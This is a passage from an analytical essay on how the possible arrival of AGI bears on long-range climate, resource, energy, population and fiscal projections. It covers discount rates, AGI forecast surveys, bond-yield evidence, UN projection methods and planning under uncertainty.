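AGI's effect on births would hardly matter for the climate this century. Kuruc (2026), in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, describes a simulation he ran with four colleagues in which every country with below-replacement fertility immediately returned to about two children per woman and stayed there. By 2100 the simulated world had 17 percent more people than the baseline, but even by 2200 it was less than 0.1°C warmer.

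Kuruc attributes this to timing. About three quarters of the Americans who will be alive in 2050 have already been born, so 10 percent fewer births would reduce the population that year by only 2.5 percent. The missing people would mostly be children, who earn and consume little. By the time a change in births greatly changes the number of adults, most of the emissions that determine eventual warming should already have occurred. The result doesn't depend on rapid decarbonisation, since the baseline has nearly 3.5°C of warming by 2100. The effect rises to a third of a degree in the worst emissions scenarios, but those already have 6°C of warming.

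Pielke's *Take the Under* (2024) gives population somewhat more weight. Replacing SSP2's population path with the lower one from SSP1 cut the century's CO₂ emissions by 11.6 percent. The same percentage cut would reduce warming by roughly 0.15°C in Hausfather's current-policy scenario, which has about 2,800 billion tonnes of emissions remaining. Pielke's simplified calculation assumes that emissions are proportional to population, so children count as much as adults. When he also lowered economic growth, some combinations reduced warming by more than 0.6°C, so even in his calculation growth matters more than population.

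If AGI halved births from 2035, the world would have 5 billion people in 2100 instead of 10.2 billion. Warming in 2100 would then be about a quarter of a degree lower, assuming emissions were proportional to population and otherwise matched the average of the current-policy scenario. That is an upper estimate, because it again treats children as average emitters. It also assumes that fewer people would mean less output. If machines did all the work, total output might not fall, and a lower population would no longer imply lower emissions.

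Kuruc adds that a smaller population could make some climate measures harder to afford. A sea wall costs the same however many taxpayers fund it, and so does removing a given amount of CO₂. Fast growth from AI would weaken this argument too, since a rich society of 5 billion could pay for either more easily than a poorer society of 10 billion.

### How much future damage counts today

Even if the projected damage for 2100 turns out to be right, AGI could change how much it should weigh in today's decisions. Economists usually convert future costs into present ones with a discount rate that follows a formula by Frank Ramsey:

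r = d + e × g

Here r is the discount rate, d is the rate at which people discount the future merely because it is later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and e measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If future people are much richer than we are, a dollar of damage will hurt them less than a dollar spent on prevention hurts us.

The table shows what $1 trillion of damage in 2100 is worth at the end of 2026, with d at 1 percent and e at 1.5 for illustration.

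| Growth of consumption per person | Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2.5 percent | $161 billion |
| 2 percent | 4 percent | $55 billion |
| 4 percent | 7 percent | $7 billion |
| 15 percent for ten years, then 2 percent | 23.5 percent, then 4 percent | $10 billion |

Someone who expects AGI to bring a decade of 15 percent growth would therefore pay less than a fifth as much to prevent the damage as someone who expects 2 percent growth throughout. On this reasoning, AGI would make climate projections less important but no less accurate.

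The main weakness is that the damage wouldn't stay at $1 trillion. A richer world has more to lose, and DICE and similar models treat climate damage as a percentage of output. If damage grows in step with output per person, the rate that matters is

r − g = d + (e − 1) × g

With e at 1.5, increasing growth from 2 to 4 percent then raises this net rate only from 2 to 3 percent, so the present value of the damage falls by about half instead of nearly nine tenths. If e is 1, growth does not affect the present value, and if e is below 1, faster growth increases it.

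The formula also applies the average growth rate to everyone. A farmer in Bangladesh who loses her land to the sea gains nothing from growth in world consumption if the profits from AI go to shareholders elsewhere. For her losses, g should be the growth rate of her own income, which could be close to zero. Money also can't replace everything that warming destroys, such as coral reefs, and people ten times richer than us would probably value a surviving reef more than we do.

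Uncertainty about growth weakens the argument further. If there is a 90 percent chance of the decade of fast growth and a 10 percent chance of 2 percent growth throughout, the table's figures imply that the damage is worth about $14 billion today. The slow-growth case accounts for nearly 40 percent of that. Severe warming could also slow growth, in which case the damage would be greatest in the futures where people were least able to bear it.

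How much weight to give these points is partly an ethical question. Ye and colleagues found that the best carbon price depended mainly on the discount rate and the harm warming does, and much less on AI's own emissions. Disagreements about their carbon price are therefore more likely to concern ethics and climate damage than AI's emissions.

### Demand for energy and materials

Forecasters project demand for energy and metals much as they project emissions. They start with population and income, estimate how many homes, cars and machines people will want, and multiply by the energy or material each needs. For metals, they subtract what recycling will supply. Flowers and colleagues expect energy use to peak at 717 exajoules in 2035, 8 percent above the current level, and fall to 672 by 2060 while electricity use doubles. Lower fertility would reduce demand, but they think a shrinking workforce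 would also push companies to automate, which would take more electricity and minerals.

Supply projections often begin with reserves, the part of a known deposit that companies can extract profitably with present technology at present prices. Dividing reserves by yearly use gives the number of years they would last if use stayed constant. If use grows at a rate g, they last only

years = ln(1 + g × R) / ln(1 + g)

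where R is the number of years at constant use. The table applies this to a metal with 50 years of reserves, and to the same metal if AI made ten times as much of it worth extracting.

| Yearly growth in use | Reserves last | With ten times the reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 years | 500 years |
| 2 percent | 35 years | 121 years |
| 15 percent | 15 years | 31 years |
| 30 percent | 11 years | 19 years |

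If demand for a resource grows 15 percent a year, a tenfold increase in reserves extends the supply by only 16 years. Better prospecting and cheaper mining can't keep up with that growth for long.

The table doesn't predict when any metal will run out, because reserves grow when prices rise or extraction gets cheaper. For decades, the world's oil reserves have equaled roughly 40 to 50 years of consumption, even as consumption has grown. Scarcity also leads people to use other materials. When cobalt became expensive, many battery makers switched to iron and phosphate. AI could speed up the search for such substitutes, so a forecaster who multiplied the number of electric cars by the cobalt in each could overestimate cobalt demand even if the number of cars was right.

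Mining is harder to speed up than chemistry. A new mine typically takes well over a decade to go from discovery through drilling, permitting and construction to production. A sudden AI boom could therefore cause shortages and high prices in its early years even if materials were abundant in the long run.

Cheaper extraction of coal, oil and gas would also be bad for the climate. Wilson and colleagues tested a 10 percent fall in the cost of extracting unconventional fossil fuels, together with 3 percent larger conventional reserves, and found only marginal effects by 2050. Those changes are small, however, and the high estimate in the 2026 preprint, a 55 percent improvement in extraction efficiency, could matter much more unless renewables got cheaper at the same time.

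The economy as a whole depends less on natural resources than these figures might suggest. Kuruc reports that resource owners earned only 2.5 to 7.5 percent of the world's income over the past 50 years, and earn less than 1 percent of income in the United States today. If farmland or ore were holding the economy back, he argues, buyers would bid up its price and its owners would collect a large share of income. He concludes that more resources per person would barely raise living standards.

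That share reflects the current balance between resources and all other inputs, which AGI could change. Suppose natural resources account for 5 percent of spending and are hard to replace, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If AI multiplied all other inputs by ten while the supply of resources stayed fixed, output would rise to 1/(0.95/10 + 0.05), or 6.9 times its starting level, and resources would take 34 percent of spending. Doubling the effective supply of resources through recycling and better mining would raise output to 8.3 times its starting level. Resources could therefore go from a minor constraint to a serious one, but only after the economy had grown far beyond any standard projection.

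### The limit set by sunlight

Energy sets a harder limit. Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, some 6,000 times the roughly 20 terawatts that people use. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would equal all that sunlight after

ln(122,000 / 20) / ln(1.30) ≈ 33 years

If world energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would take about 33 years to match the rate at which Earth absorbs solar energy. At 15 percent growth it would take 62 years, and at 2 percent about 440. So energy use on Earth could not grow by 30 percent a year from 2030 to 2100, whatever AGI invented.

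Heat would become a problem well before that. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which today is far too little to affect the global temperature. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, this heat would reach 1 percent of absorbed sunlight after 16 years. If the energy came from nuclear fission or fusion, the heat would eventually warm the planet by nearly 2°C, even without any CO₂ emissions. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because they mostly capture sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. They would need a lot of land, though. After ten years of the same growth, energy use would be about 276 terawatts. Large solar farms in sunny places typically yield 10 to 20 watts per square metre, so the panels would cover roughly a tenth to a fifth of all land.

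These are limits on energy, and output can grow faster than energy use. For output to grow by 30 percent a year while energy use grew by 5 percent, energy per unit of output would have to fall by 19 percent a year. That would be extraordinary for steel or transport, but it is less far-fetched for computing, where the energy used for a given calculation has fallen for decades. If energy per unit of output fell by 5 percent a year, the 33 years would become 41.

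Moving industry into space would also postpone the limit. The Sun emits about 3 billion times as much energy as Earth absorbs, but if energy use grew 30 percent a year, people would be using all of it after another 83 years. Growth at that pace must therefore be temporary, as long as it needs energy in roughly the usual proportion. A projection to 2100 can still fail long before the limit matters. Ten years of 30 percent growth, followed by a return to 2 percent, would leave output in 2100 about 11 times what it would be under steady 2 percent growth. Even if energy use rose at the same pace during those ten years, it would reach only 0.2 percent of the sunlight that Earth absorbs.

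## The probability of AGI and the ranges that forecasters publish

A decade of 30 percent annual growth would make almost any projection of output in 2100 far too low. How much this matters to the projection's users depends on how likely AGI is to arrive in time to cause such growth, and on whether the forecaster's published range already includes the resulting output.

### How likely forecasters think AGI is

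The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The survey's milestone is a commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running the AI must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces.

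The median expert and the median superforecaster both saw an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The institute then asked for a date, assuming that this happens. The median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates leave out the futures in which AGI doesn't arrive this century, so an overall probability has to be multiplied by 80 percent. For the experts, this gives roughly:

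| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance passes one half in about 2057, seven years after the date that headlines would quote.

Reaching the milestone wouldn't necessarily change the economy. An AI that cost five times as much as an accountant would qualify, but few firms would replace their accountants with it. An AI only as good as the average lawyer, engineer and accountant would not qualify, yet it could put many of them out of work.

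The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, which corresponds to electricity, a technology that left growth in the leading economies roughly unchanged. They gave a combined 35 percent to the two levels above it, which correspond to agriculture and the rise of humans. This combined figure is well above the 20 percent chance they gave to AGI by 2039. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the 35 percent is an average and the 20 percent comes from medians, but they suggest that some experts expect AI to transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

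Other forecasters have used different milestones, so their dates can't be compared directly. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) lists several earlier forecasts, which appear here with two from 2026.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, 2022 | AI outperforms people at all tasks | about 2059 |
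| Ajeya Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| Tom Davidson, 2023 | Transformative AI | 2043 |
| Scott Alexander, 2026 | AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AGI as defined by the institute, if before 2100 | 2050 |

Individual forecasters also change their minds quickly. According to FutureSearch, the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed back their predicted dates for AGI during 2025, then brought them forward in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. Such changes hardly affect a forecast of output in 2100, but they might affect a forecast for 2040.

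The institute's panel was probably too cautious about software. It forecast AI's time horizon, which the evaluation group METR measures as the length of software task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, in hours of expert human work. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Fewer than one and a half more doublings would take the record to eight hours, which the median expert expected only by 2030. But the panel's milestone for AGI covers every non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the jobs that are hardest for AI, and fast progress on software is weak evidence about those.

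### Evidence from interest rates

Investors' expectations are another source of evidence. Chow and colleagues argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in twenty years or expect AI to kill them, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

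The formula that economists use to discount climate damage gives the size of the effect, once it includes a yearly risk of extinction, p:

r = d + p + e × g

With impatience (d) at 1 percent, e at 1 and consumption growing by 2 percent a year, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If everyone were certain of 30 percent growth, the rate would be 31 percent.

But nobody is certain, which makes the effect much smaller. Suppose investors see a 40 percent chance of a decade of 30 percent growth before a 30-year bond matures, and otherwise expect 2 percent growth. In the fast-growth case, people end up about 11 times as rich as they would have been, so a dollar is worth an eleventh as much to them. The bond is then worth 0.6 + 0.4/11, or about 64 percent, of what it would be worth without AGI. Over 30 years, that lower price adds 1.5 percentage points to the annual yield. The table gives the extra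 yield for other cases.

| Chance before the bond matures | Decade of 15 percent growth | Decade of 30 percent growth | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.2 points | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 40 percent | 1.1 points | 1.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 90 percent | 3.3 points | 5.7 points | 7.7 points |

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked government bonds, whose yields measure real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. These bonds have existed for only a few decades, so the observations overlap heavily and the correlation is only suggestive. They found similar results for more countries when they estimated real rates from surveys of expected inflation. They focused on long-term rates because the link can reverse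 in the short run, as when a central bank raises rates and slows the economy.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and investors who feared extinction would pay less for any share. AI shares could also boom just because investors expect AI companies to take business from other firms.

Yields on 30-year inflation-linked US bonds rose from below zero in 2021 to around 2.5 percent in 2025. Higher policy rates and government borrowing can explain much of the rise, and 2.5 percent is about what the formula gives with no AI. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects long-term rates to rise gradually in 2027 and then stay relatively stable, so it evidently doesn't expect investors to start preparing for explosive growth.

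*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. They would have risen if each release had convinced investors that explosive growth or extinction was closer. The new models may have made these extreme outcomes look less likely, but there were few releases, and other news moves bond prices every day.

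Interest rates might stay low even if AGI were coming. An office worker who expects AI to take her job will save more, and if enough people do the same, rates could fall. Chow and colleagues find that their basic result holds in models where people can't fully insure against such losses, but this doesn't show how strong the fear of losing work would be. Investors who foresee AGI may also have too little money to move the market, or be unwilling to wait decades for a bet to pay off. A bet on extinction never pays off, so anyone who expects it can gain only by borrowing and spending beforehand.

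The evidence from interest rates therefore counts mainly against the claim that investors are nearly sure of explosive growth or extinction within 30 years. It can hardly test the panel's view. If AGI has a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050, and half of those cases bring a decade of 30 percent growth soon enough to affect a 30-year bond, the bond's yield should be about 0.7 percentage points higher. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or monetary policy could easily hide a difference of that size.

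### How demographers calculate a range

The UN Population Division bases its range for fertility on trends between 1950 and 2023. Its demographers fit a curve to how fast fertility has fallen at each level, usually quickly at first and more slowly near two births per woman. They then generate 2,000 paths for each country, with random departures from the curve like those in the past. Once a country's fertility has finished falling, it fluctuates around a long-run level, which they estimate from 39 countries that have already reached that stage.

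An exercise in the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) shows how past variation limits such a range. Its demographers studied the errors in UN fertility forecasts for industrial countries and fitted an equation for five-year periods:

next gap = 0.626 × present gap + random shock

The gap is the difference between actual and projected births per woman, and the shock has a standard deviation of 0.25 births. In the long run, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.25/√(1 − 0.626²), or 0.32, so 95 percent of outcomes lie within about 0.6 births of the projection. If the projection were 1.6 births per woman, the probability of fertility reaching 3.2 or higher in a given period would be about one in three million. That probability is based entirely on the size of earlier errors, without considering how AGI, or anything else, might affect families.

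In the UN's life expectancy projections, demographers cap the expected long-run gain at about 0.13 years per calendar year, partly because the age of the oldest women at death has risen at a similar pace in countries such as Sweden. In a country where women already live very long, that allows about ten more years by 2101, plus some random variation. Medicine that doubled lifespans would push life expectancy far outside the UN's range. In *Developing and implementing the UN's probabilistic population projections* (Alexander and Raftery, 2024), the statistician Adrian Raftery explains that such limits came from published research and the judgement of UN staff, so even a statistical range includes some opinion.

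Forecasters sometimes leave out extreme events that have already happened. The UN's demographers excluded 2020 and 2021 from their life-expectancy model because of COVID-19. This is sensible for estimating a trend, which two terrible years would distort, but it also removes evidence about how bad a year can be. Foreman and colleagues similarly warn in *Forecasting life expectancy, years of life lost, and all-cause and cause-specific mortality* (2018) that they did not forecast an influenza pandemic on the scale of 1918.

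A model fitted only to the historical record in effect gives AGI a probability of zero, because an event that has never happened doesn't affect an estimate of past variation. That doesn't make AGI unlikely. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not occurred in n years, the data are compatible with a yearly probability of up to about 3/n. AGI did not arrive in the 74 years from 1950 to 2023, so on that evidence alone its yearly probability could be as high as 4 percent, which would give it about a 95 percent chance of arriving by 2100. Whether the right figure is 95 percent or zero can't be determined from the historical record alone.

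AGI would also weaken the main reason why world projections are more accurate than national ones. The National Research Council found that the average error for a country was about eight times the error for the world, largely because forecasts that were too high in some places offset others that were too low. AGI could push births or deaths in the same direction almost everywhere. If seven regions of equal size have independent errors, the percentage error in their total is about 1/√7, or 38 percent, of the typical regional percentage error. If all the errors go the same way, they don't offset each other, and a world range that assumes independence would be too narrow by a factor of about 2.6, even if each regional range had the right width.

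Some demographers forecast the causes of population change, such as schooling, instead of relying on past trends. Vollset and colleagues (2020) did this in *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*, and they criticise the UN's approach for assuming that the causes of births and deaths will keep changing as they have in the past. Their method makes it easier to ask what would happen if girls stayed in school longer. It would help forecast population after AGI only if education still had the same effect on births when schooling no longer led to a job.

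### The record of errors

Population forecasts have sometimes been badly wrong even without AGI. In *The Projection Problem* (2003), the biologist Robert Wyman recalls that Frank Notestein, then the leading American demographer, projected in 1945 that the world would have 3.3 billion people in 2000. It had about 6.1 billion. The table compares that error with two by the UN, one reported by the National Research Council and the other in Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*.

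| Forecast | Projected | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population in 2000, Notestein in 1945 | 3.3 billion | 6.1 billion | 46% too low |
| North American population in 2000, Notestein in 1945 | 176 million | 306 million | 42% too low |
| World population in 2000, UN in 1958 | 6.28 billion | 6.06 billion | 4% too high |
| South Korean births in 2023, UN | 350,000 | 230,000 | 52% too high |

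The UN's 1958 projection looked 42 years ahead and was far more accurate than one Notestein had made only 13 years earlier. This was probably because the UN's demographers had seen the post-war baby boom and the fall in death rates from antibiotics and better public health, not because they were much cleverer. Notestein wrote just before most of that happened. If AGI changed births or deaths as much as those developments did, the projections made just before it would probably be the worst, and demographers might be forecasting well again a decade or two later.

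Most UN projections of world population since the 1960s have missed by 1 or 2 percent, according to Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023). For individual countries, the National Research Council found an average error of 17 percent after 30 years. The errors were largest for young children and the very old. In Europe and North America, UN projections made 15 years ahead put the number of children under five 12 percent too high and the number of people over 80 12 percent too low. AGI would affect the same groups first, by changing births and old-age deaths, so its effect would be hardest to distinguish from ordinary forecasting error in the figures for those groups.

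An error in projected births has little effect on a country's total population at first. South Korea had 120,000 fewer births in 2023 than projected. That was about a third of the projected number but only 0.2 percent of the country's population. If births stayed that far below the projection for 30 years, the country would have 3.6 million fewer children and young adults than projected, equal to about 7 percent of its present population.

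Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that the UN stands to lose by abandoning a story about overpopulation that it told for 60 years. He thinks this helps explain why its fertility figures are too high. But he admits that in 2001 he would have predicted fertility of about 1.7 or 1.8 for Colombia in 2026, and it is about 1.1. So he would have made a similar mistake without the UN's incentives.

Gilman thinks the problem can't be fixed. A projection to 2100 depends on the choices of women who will have children in the 2070s and 2080s. They haven't been born, so nobody can survey or observe them. In his view, the demographer has to rely instead on beliefs about gender, culture and progress.

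The UN's own methods give him some support. When Raftery's team built its first statistical model of fertility, for the 2010 edition, it assumed that countries would on average end up at the replacement level of 2.1 births per woman. This raised the projections for many countries, and after demographers objected, the team estimated the level from data and got 1.85. In the 2024 edition, the projected average in 2100 for countries that have completed their fertility decline is 1.62, with a 95 percent interval from 1.33 to 1.85. The original assumption of 2.1 is now well outside that interval, for reasons unrelated to AI.

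However, Gilman goes too far when he concludes that no evidence bears on these choices. Dozens of countries have passed through low fertility, and their experience is some guide to what women elsewhere will do. The UN's 1968 projection for 2000 was only 7 percent too high, even though many of the women who had children in the 1990s had not been born when the UN made it. Gilman's argument is more convincing for 2100, because none of the UN's 75-year projections has yet reached its target date. It would be stronger still if AGI arrived, because nobody has raised children in a society where AI can do nearly all work.

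### Adding outside judgement

In *Forecasting Population in an Uncertain World* (2025), the demographer Ronald Lee argues that forecasters need new methods because of recent surprises in the economy, the environment, and birth and death rates. He recommends using Bayesian models more, since they combine historical data with information from other sources. That information could include expert judgement about AGI.

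Climate economists have already needed projections that run for centuries, because carbon dioxide emitted today causes damage for that long. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert et al., 2022) used projections of population, output and emissions that run for about 300 years. For this purpose, Raftery and Hana Ševčíková extended the UN's population method to 2300 by adding expert review, as Raftery describes in the Fields Institute's *Very Long-Term Probabilistic Population Projections*.

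Demographers could add AGI to the UN's 2,000 paths in much the same way. On the panel's figures, AGI would arrive by 2050 in about 800 of them. They would then need new birth and death rates for those 800 paths. Since AGI could raise or lower births, they would have to raise some paths and lower others. The central projection might barely move, while the range for 2100 became much wider.

Experts are a weak source for the probability of AGI. The National Research Council warns that they are often overconfident and may understand the question differently. But forecasters who leave AGI out of a projection are also making a judgement, because they assume that its probability or its effect is close to zero. Few members of the institute's panel would agree that the probability is that low.

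### How the US budget office treats AI

Official economic forecasters include AI only as a modest new technology. The CBO expects productivity to grow faster over the next decade, partly because of wider use of generative AI. According to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026), AI adds 0.1 percentage points to the growth forecast for 2026 to 2036. If that is a yearly gain, AI would make the economy about 1 percent larger after ten years. Even in the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises output more, by 1.6 percent by 2030.

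The CBO's explanation, quoted in Quartz, is that such technologies "typically take years to integrate into business processes". It bases its estimate on the applications "currently in production", so the 0.1 points are a forecast of what existing tools will do, with no weight given to the possibility of AGI.

The range around the forecast doesn't cover AGI either. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives average growth of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 and a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 lies between 0.5 and 3.9 percent. If the range for 2030 were equally wide, the 5.4 percent growth in Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario would be about two standard deviations above the forecast. The 15.4 percent in their extreme scenario would be eight standard deviations above it, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution.

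The CBO's ten-year forecast is defensible because the panel's figures put the chance of AGI by 2036 below 20 percent, and firms would need time to adopt it. The CBO's longer projections are harder to defend as forecasts. It projects that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056, but the panel's figures put the chance of AGI by 2056 at nearly 50 percent.

A modest boost from AI would change that projection a great deal. If AI raised annual growth by one percentage point from 2027 to 2056, GDP would end up 34 percent larger, and the same debt would equal about 130 percent of GDP, even before counting extra tax revenue. But if Chow and colleagues are right, interest rates would rise once investors expected the growth, possibly years before it arrived, so AGI could worsen the government's finances before improving them. An extra 1.5 points of interest on debt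 equal to a year's output would eventually cost 1.5 percent of GDP a year.

### Mixing the branches

A forecaster who wants to include AGI can treat it as a separate branch with its own probability. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that output follows its old trend and reaches 4.3 times today's level by 2100. There is a 25 percent chance that AGI brings a decade of 30 percent growth, which takes output to 49 times today's level, and a 5 percent chance of a collapse to zero. The mean is

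0.70 × 4.3 + 0.25 × 49 + 0.05 × 0 ≈ 15.3

The median is 4.3 because the collapse has a probability well below one half, while the collapse and the trend together have a probability above one half.

These weights are illustrative but compatible with the panel's answers. If AGI has an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and such a boom has a 25 percent chance, a little under a third of the futures with AGI include a boom.

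The next table keeps the chance of collapse at 5 percent and moves probability from the trend to AGI.

| Chance of the AGI boom | Chance of the trend | Median output in 2100 | Mean output in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 85% | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 25% | 70% | 4.3 | 15.3 |
| 45% | 50% | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| 55% | 40% | 49 | 28.7 |

A forecaster who dismisses AGI and one who gives the boom a 45 percent chance would publish the same median, which would hide their disagreement about the century. Near even odds, the median instead exaggerates small disagreements. Forecasters who put the chance of a boom at 49 and 51 percent would publish medians of 4.3 and 49.

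Real forecasts are less abrupt because output could vary within each branch. If ordinary growth could be anywhere between 1 and 3 percent, the trend branch would run from about 2 to 9 times today's output and the AGI branch from about 26 to 91 times. With a 25 percent chance of the boom, the median would rise a little, to around 5 times today's output, but it still would not reflect the second group of outcomes.

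The mean does change whenever the probability of AGI changes, but it is a poor description of what will happen. In the original example, it is about 15 times today's output, which falls in the gap between the two branches. A single range would also hide the gap, because a reader who saw "2 to 91" would probably assume that the middle was most likely.

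## What projections are good for if AGI is likely

When a forecaster treats AGI as a separate scenario, the ordinary projection still describes the scenario without AGI. A pension ministry or a coastal city that expects AGI can therefore use that projection to prepare for the chance that AGI doesn't come.

### Planning for the branch without AGI

The National Research Council notes that population forecasters sometimes exclude global nuclear war or a collision with a large comet, and that the planning their projections inform would matter little after such an event. Excluding these events is harmless while they are improbable. But if AGI is likely, a planner who prepares only for futures without it will probably waste the money, so each measure has to save more in those futures to justify its cost.

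If the chance of no AGI is 50 percent, a measure that saves money only in that case has to save more than twice its cost to be worthwhile. At the 5 to 10 percent chance given in *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, it has to save more than 10 to 20 times its cost. The table multiplies the saving by the chance of no AGI for a hypothetical pension reform and sea wall, in billions of dollars.

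| | Cost | Saving by 2100 without AGI | Expected saving at 50% | At 10% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension reform | 10 | 60 | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Sea wall | 1 | 15 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Both are worthwhile at even odds. At 10 percent only the sea wall is, and at 5 percent neither.

This calculation assumes that AGI wipes out all of the savings, including any made before it arrives. But a wall finished in 2030 could prevent a flood in 2031. Allowing for that gives

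expected saving = p × total saving + (1 − p) × saving made before AGI

where p is the probability that AGI doesn't come by 2100. Suppose the wall's savings are spread evenly over 2031 to 2100. The pension reform affects only younger workers, so its savings are spread evenly over 2051 to 2100. With p at 5 percent, the expected savings in billions of dollars are:

| If AGI comes, it comes at the end of | Sea wall (cost 1) | Pension reform (cost 10) |
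|---|---|---|
| 2037 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 2050 | 4.8 | 3 |
| 2065 | 7.9 | 20 |
| 2080 | 10.9 | 37 |

Someone who is 95 percent sure of AGI should therefore still build the wall, even if she expects it in 2037. She should support the pension reform only if she expects AGI in about 2057 or later. A real wall would save less in its first years and more as the sea rose, so AGI's arrival date would matter more than the table shows.

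The pension reform may look worse here than it should, because its burden on workers could also come late. If a law raises the retirement age from 2045 and AGI arrives in 2040, parliament can repeal it before anyone has worked an extra day. The reform would then have neither burdened workers nor saved money, so the probability of AGI would hardly affect the decision. The sea wall is different because the city can't recover the money it spends on concrete. But the sea would keep rising after AGI, so the wall would remain useful unless machines could build a better one for almost nothing. If the city won't need a wall until 2070, it can wait to see whether they can.

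Borrowing can also lower the saving needed to justify the cost. After a decade of 30 percent growth, repaying a dollar might hurt people only an eleventh as much as it would without the boom. If the repayments fall after the boom and the chance of no AGI is 5 percent, the average burden of repaying a dollar is 0.05 + 0.95/11, or about 0.14. The saving then has to be only 2.7 times the cost, instead of 20 times. This works only if the city can borrow at today's interest rates, since lenders who expected the boom would charge more.

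### When "AI will fix it" is a good answer

People who worry about falling birth rates often hear that AI will solve the problem first. Some reply that one could dismiss almost any problem that way, including climate change and the dangers of AGI itself. This objection is a good reason to ask for more than a bare assertion, but it doesn't show that the dismissal is always wrong.

Dismissing a projected problem because of AGI is reasonable if most of the harm would come after AGI, people could reverse any earlier harm, AI would supply what is missing, and someone would be willing and able to use it. A shortage of workers in 2090 meets these conditions fairly well, if AGI comes with capable robots. A pension fund that runs out of money in 2035 may not, because its pensioners need an income before AGI has had much effect. The extinction of a species doesn't meet them because people can't reverse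 it, and a famine caused by a blockade may continue however much food machines can grow.

The effect of AI on the best carbon tax depends on what kind of technology AI is assumed to be. When Ye and colleagues assumed that AI would resemble earlier information technology, it helped people adapt to a hotter climate, which lowered the best tax for 2050 from $132 to $105 a tonne. On those figures, expecting AI justifies cutting the tax by about a fifth, but not abandoning it. Under the assumption that AI would resemble an industrial revolution, the best tax for 2100 rose from $356 to $557 a tonne.

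Climate policy could also increase investment in AI. In the industrial-revolution case, limiting warming to 2°C raised the optimal rate of AI investment in 2100 from 5.1 to 12.7 percent of output, because severe warming would reduce the return on that investment. Forgoing climate policy in the expectation that AI will solve the problem may therefore slow the development of AI. The result depends on the model's estimate of climate damage, and it describes what an ideal planner would invest rather than what companies would.

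The argument that AGI would make projections obsolete is weakest for the dangers of AI itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, accepts that people can leave some problems to a later superintelligence that shares human goals. But other problems would arise before such a system existed, and some solutions have to start early. For example, countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead, but once one country was ahead, it would have little reason to agree.

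### Counting on a windfall

Sumner warned governments against betting their finances on AI, and an older version of that bet relied on growth that didn't happen. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* revisits the economist Arnold Kling's account of a race between economic growth and spending on pensions and health care. Kling thought the United States could easily pay off its debt if output per person in 2025 was more than five times its level when he wrote. By the think tank's figures, output per person was about $44,000 in 2005 and has since risen to about $70,000, or 1.6 times as much.

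Even an AI boom might not fix the federal budget. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates that if AI raised annual productivity growth outside farming and government by half a percentage point, output would be about 16 percent higher after thirty years. Federal debt would reach 136 percent of GDP instead of the 175 percent that the Congressional Budget Office projects. Of that 39-point improvement, 30 points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, retired Americans' pensions rise with prices, so they would fall behind wages.

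The three economists doubt that politicians would let this happen. Over recent decades, Congress has kept taxes and much of its spending roughly stable as a share of GDP. If it kept all non-interest spending from falling behind GDP, only about 9 percentage points of the improvement would remain, and debt would still reach about 166 percent of GDP.

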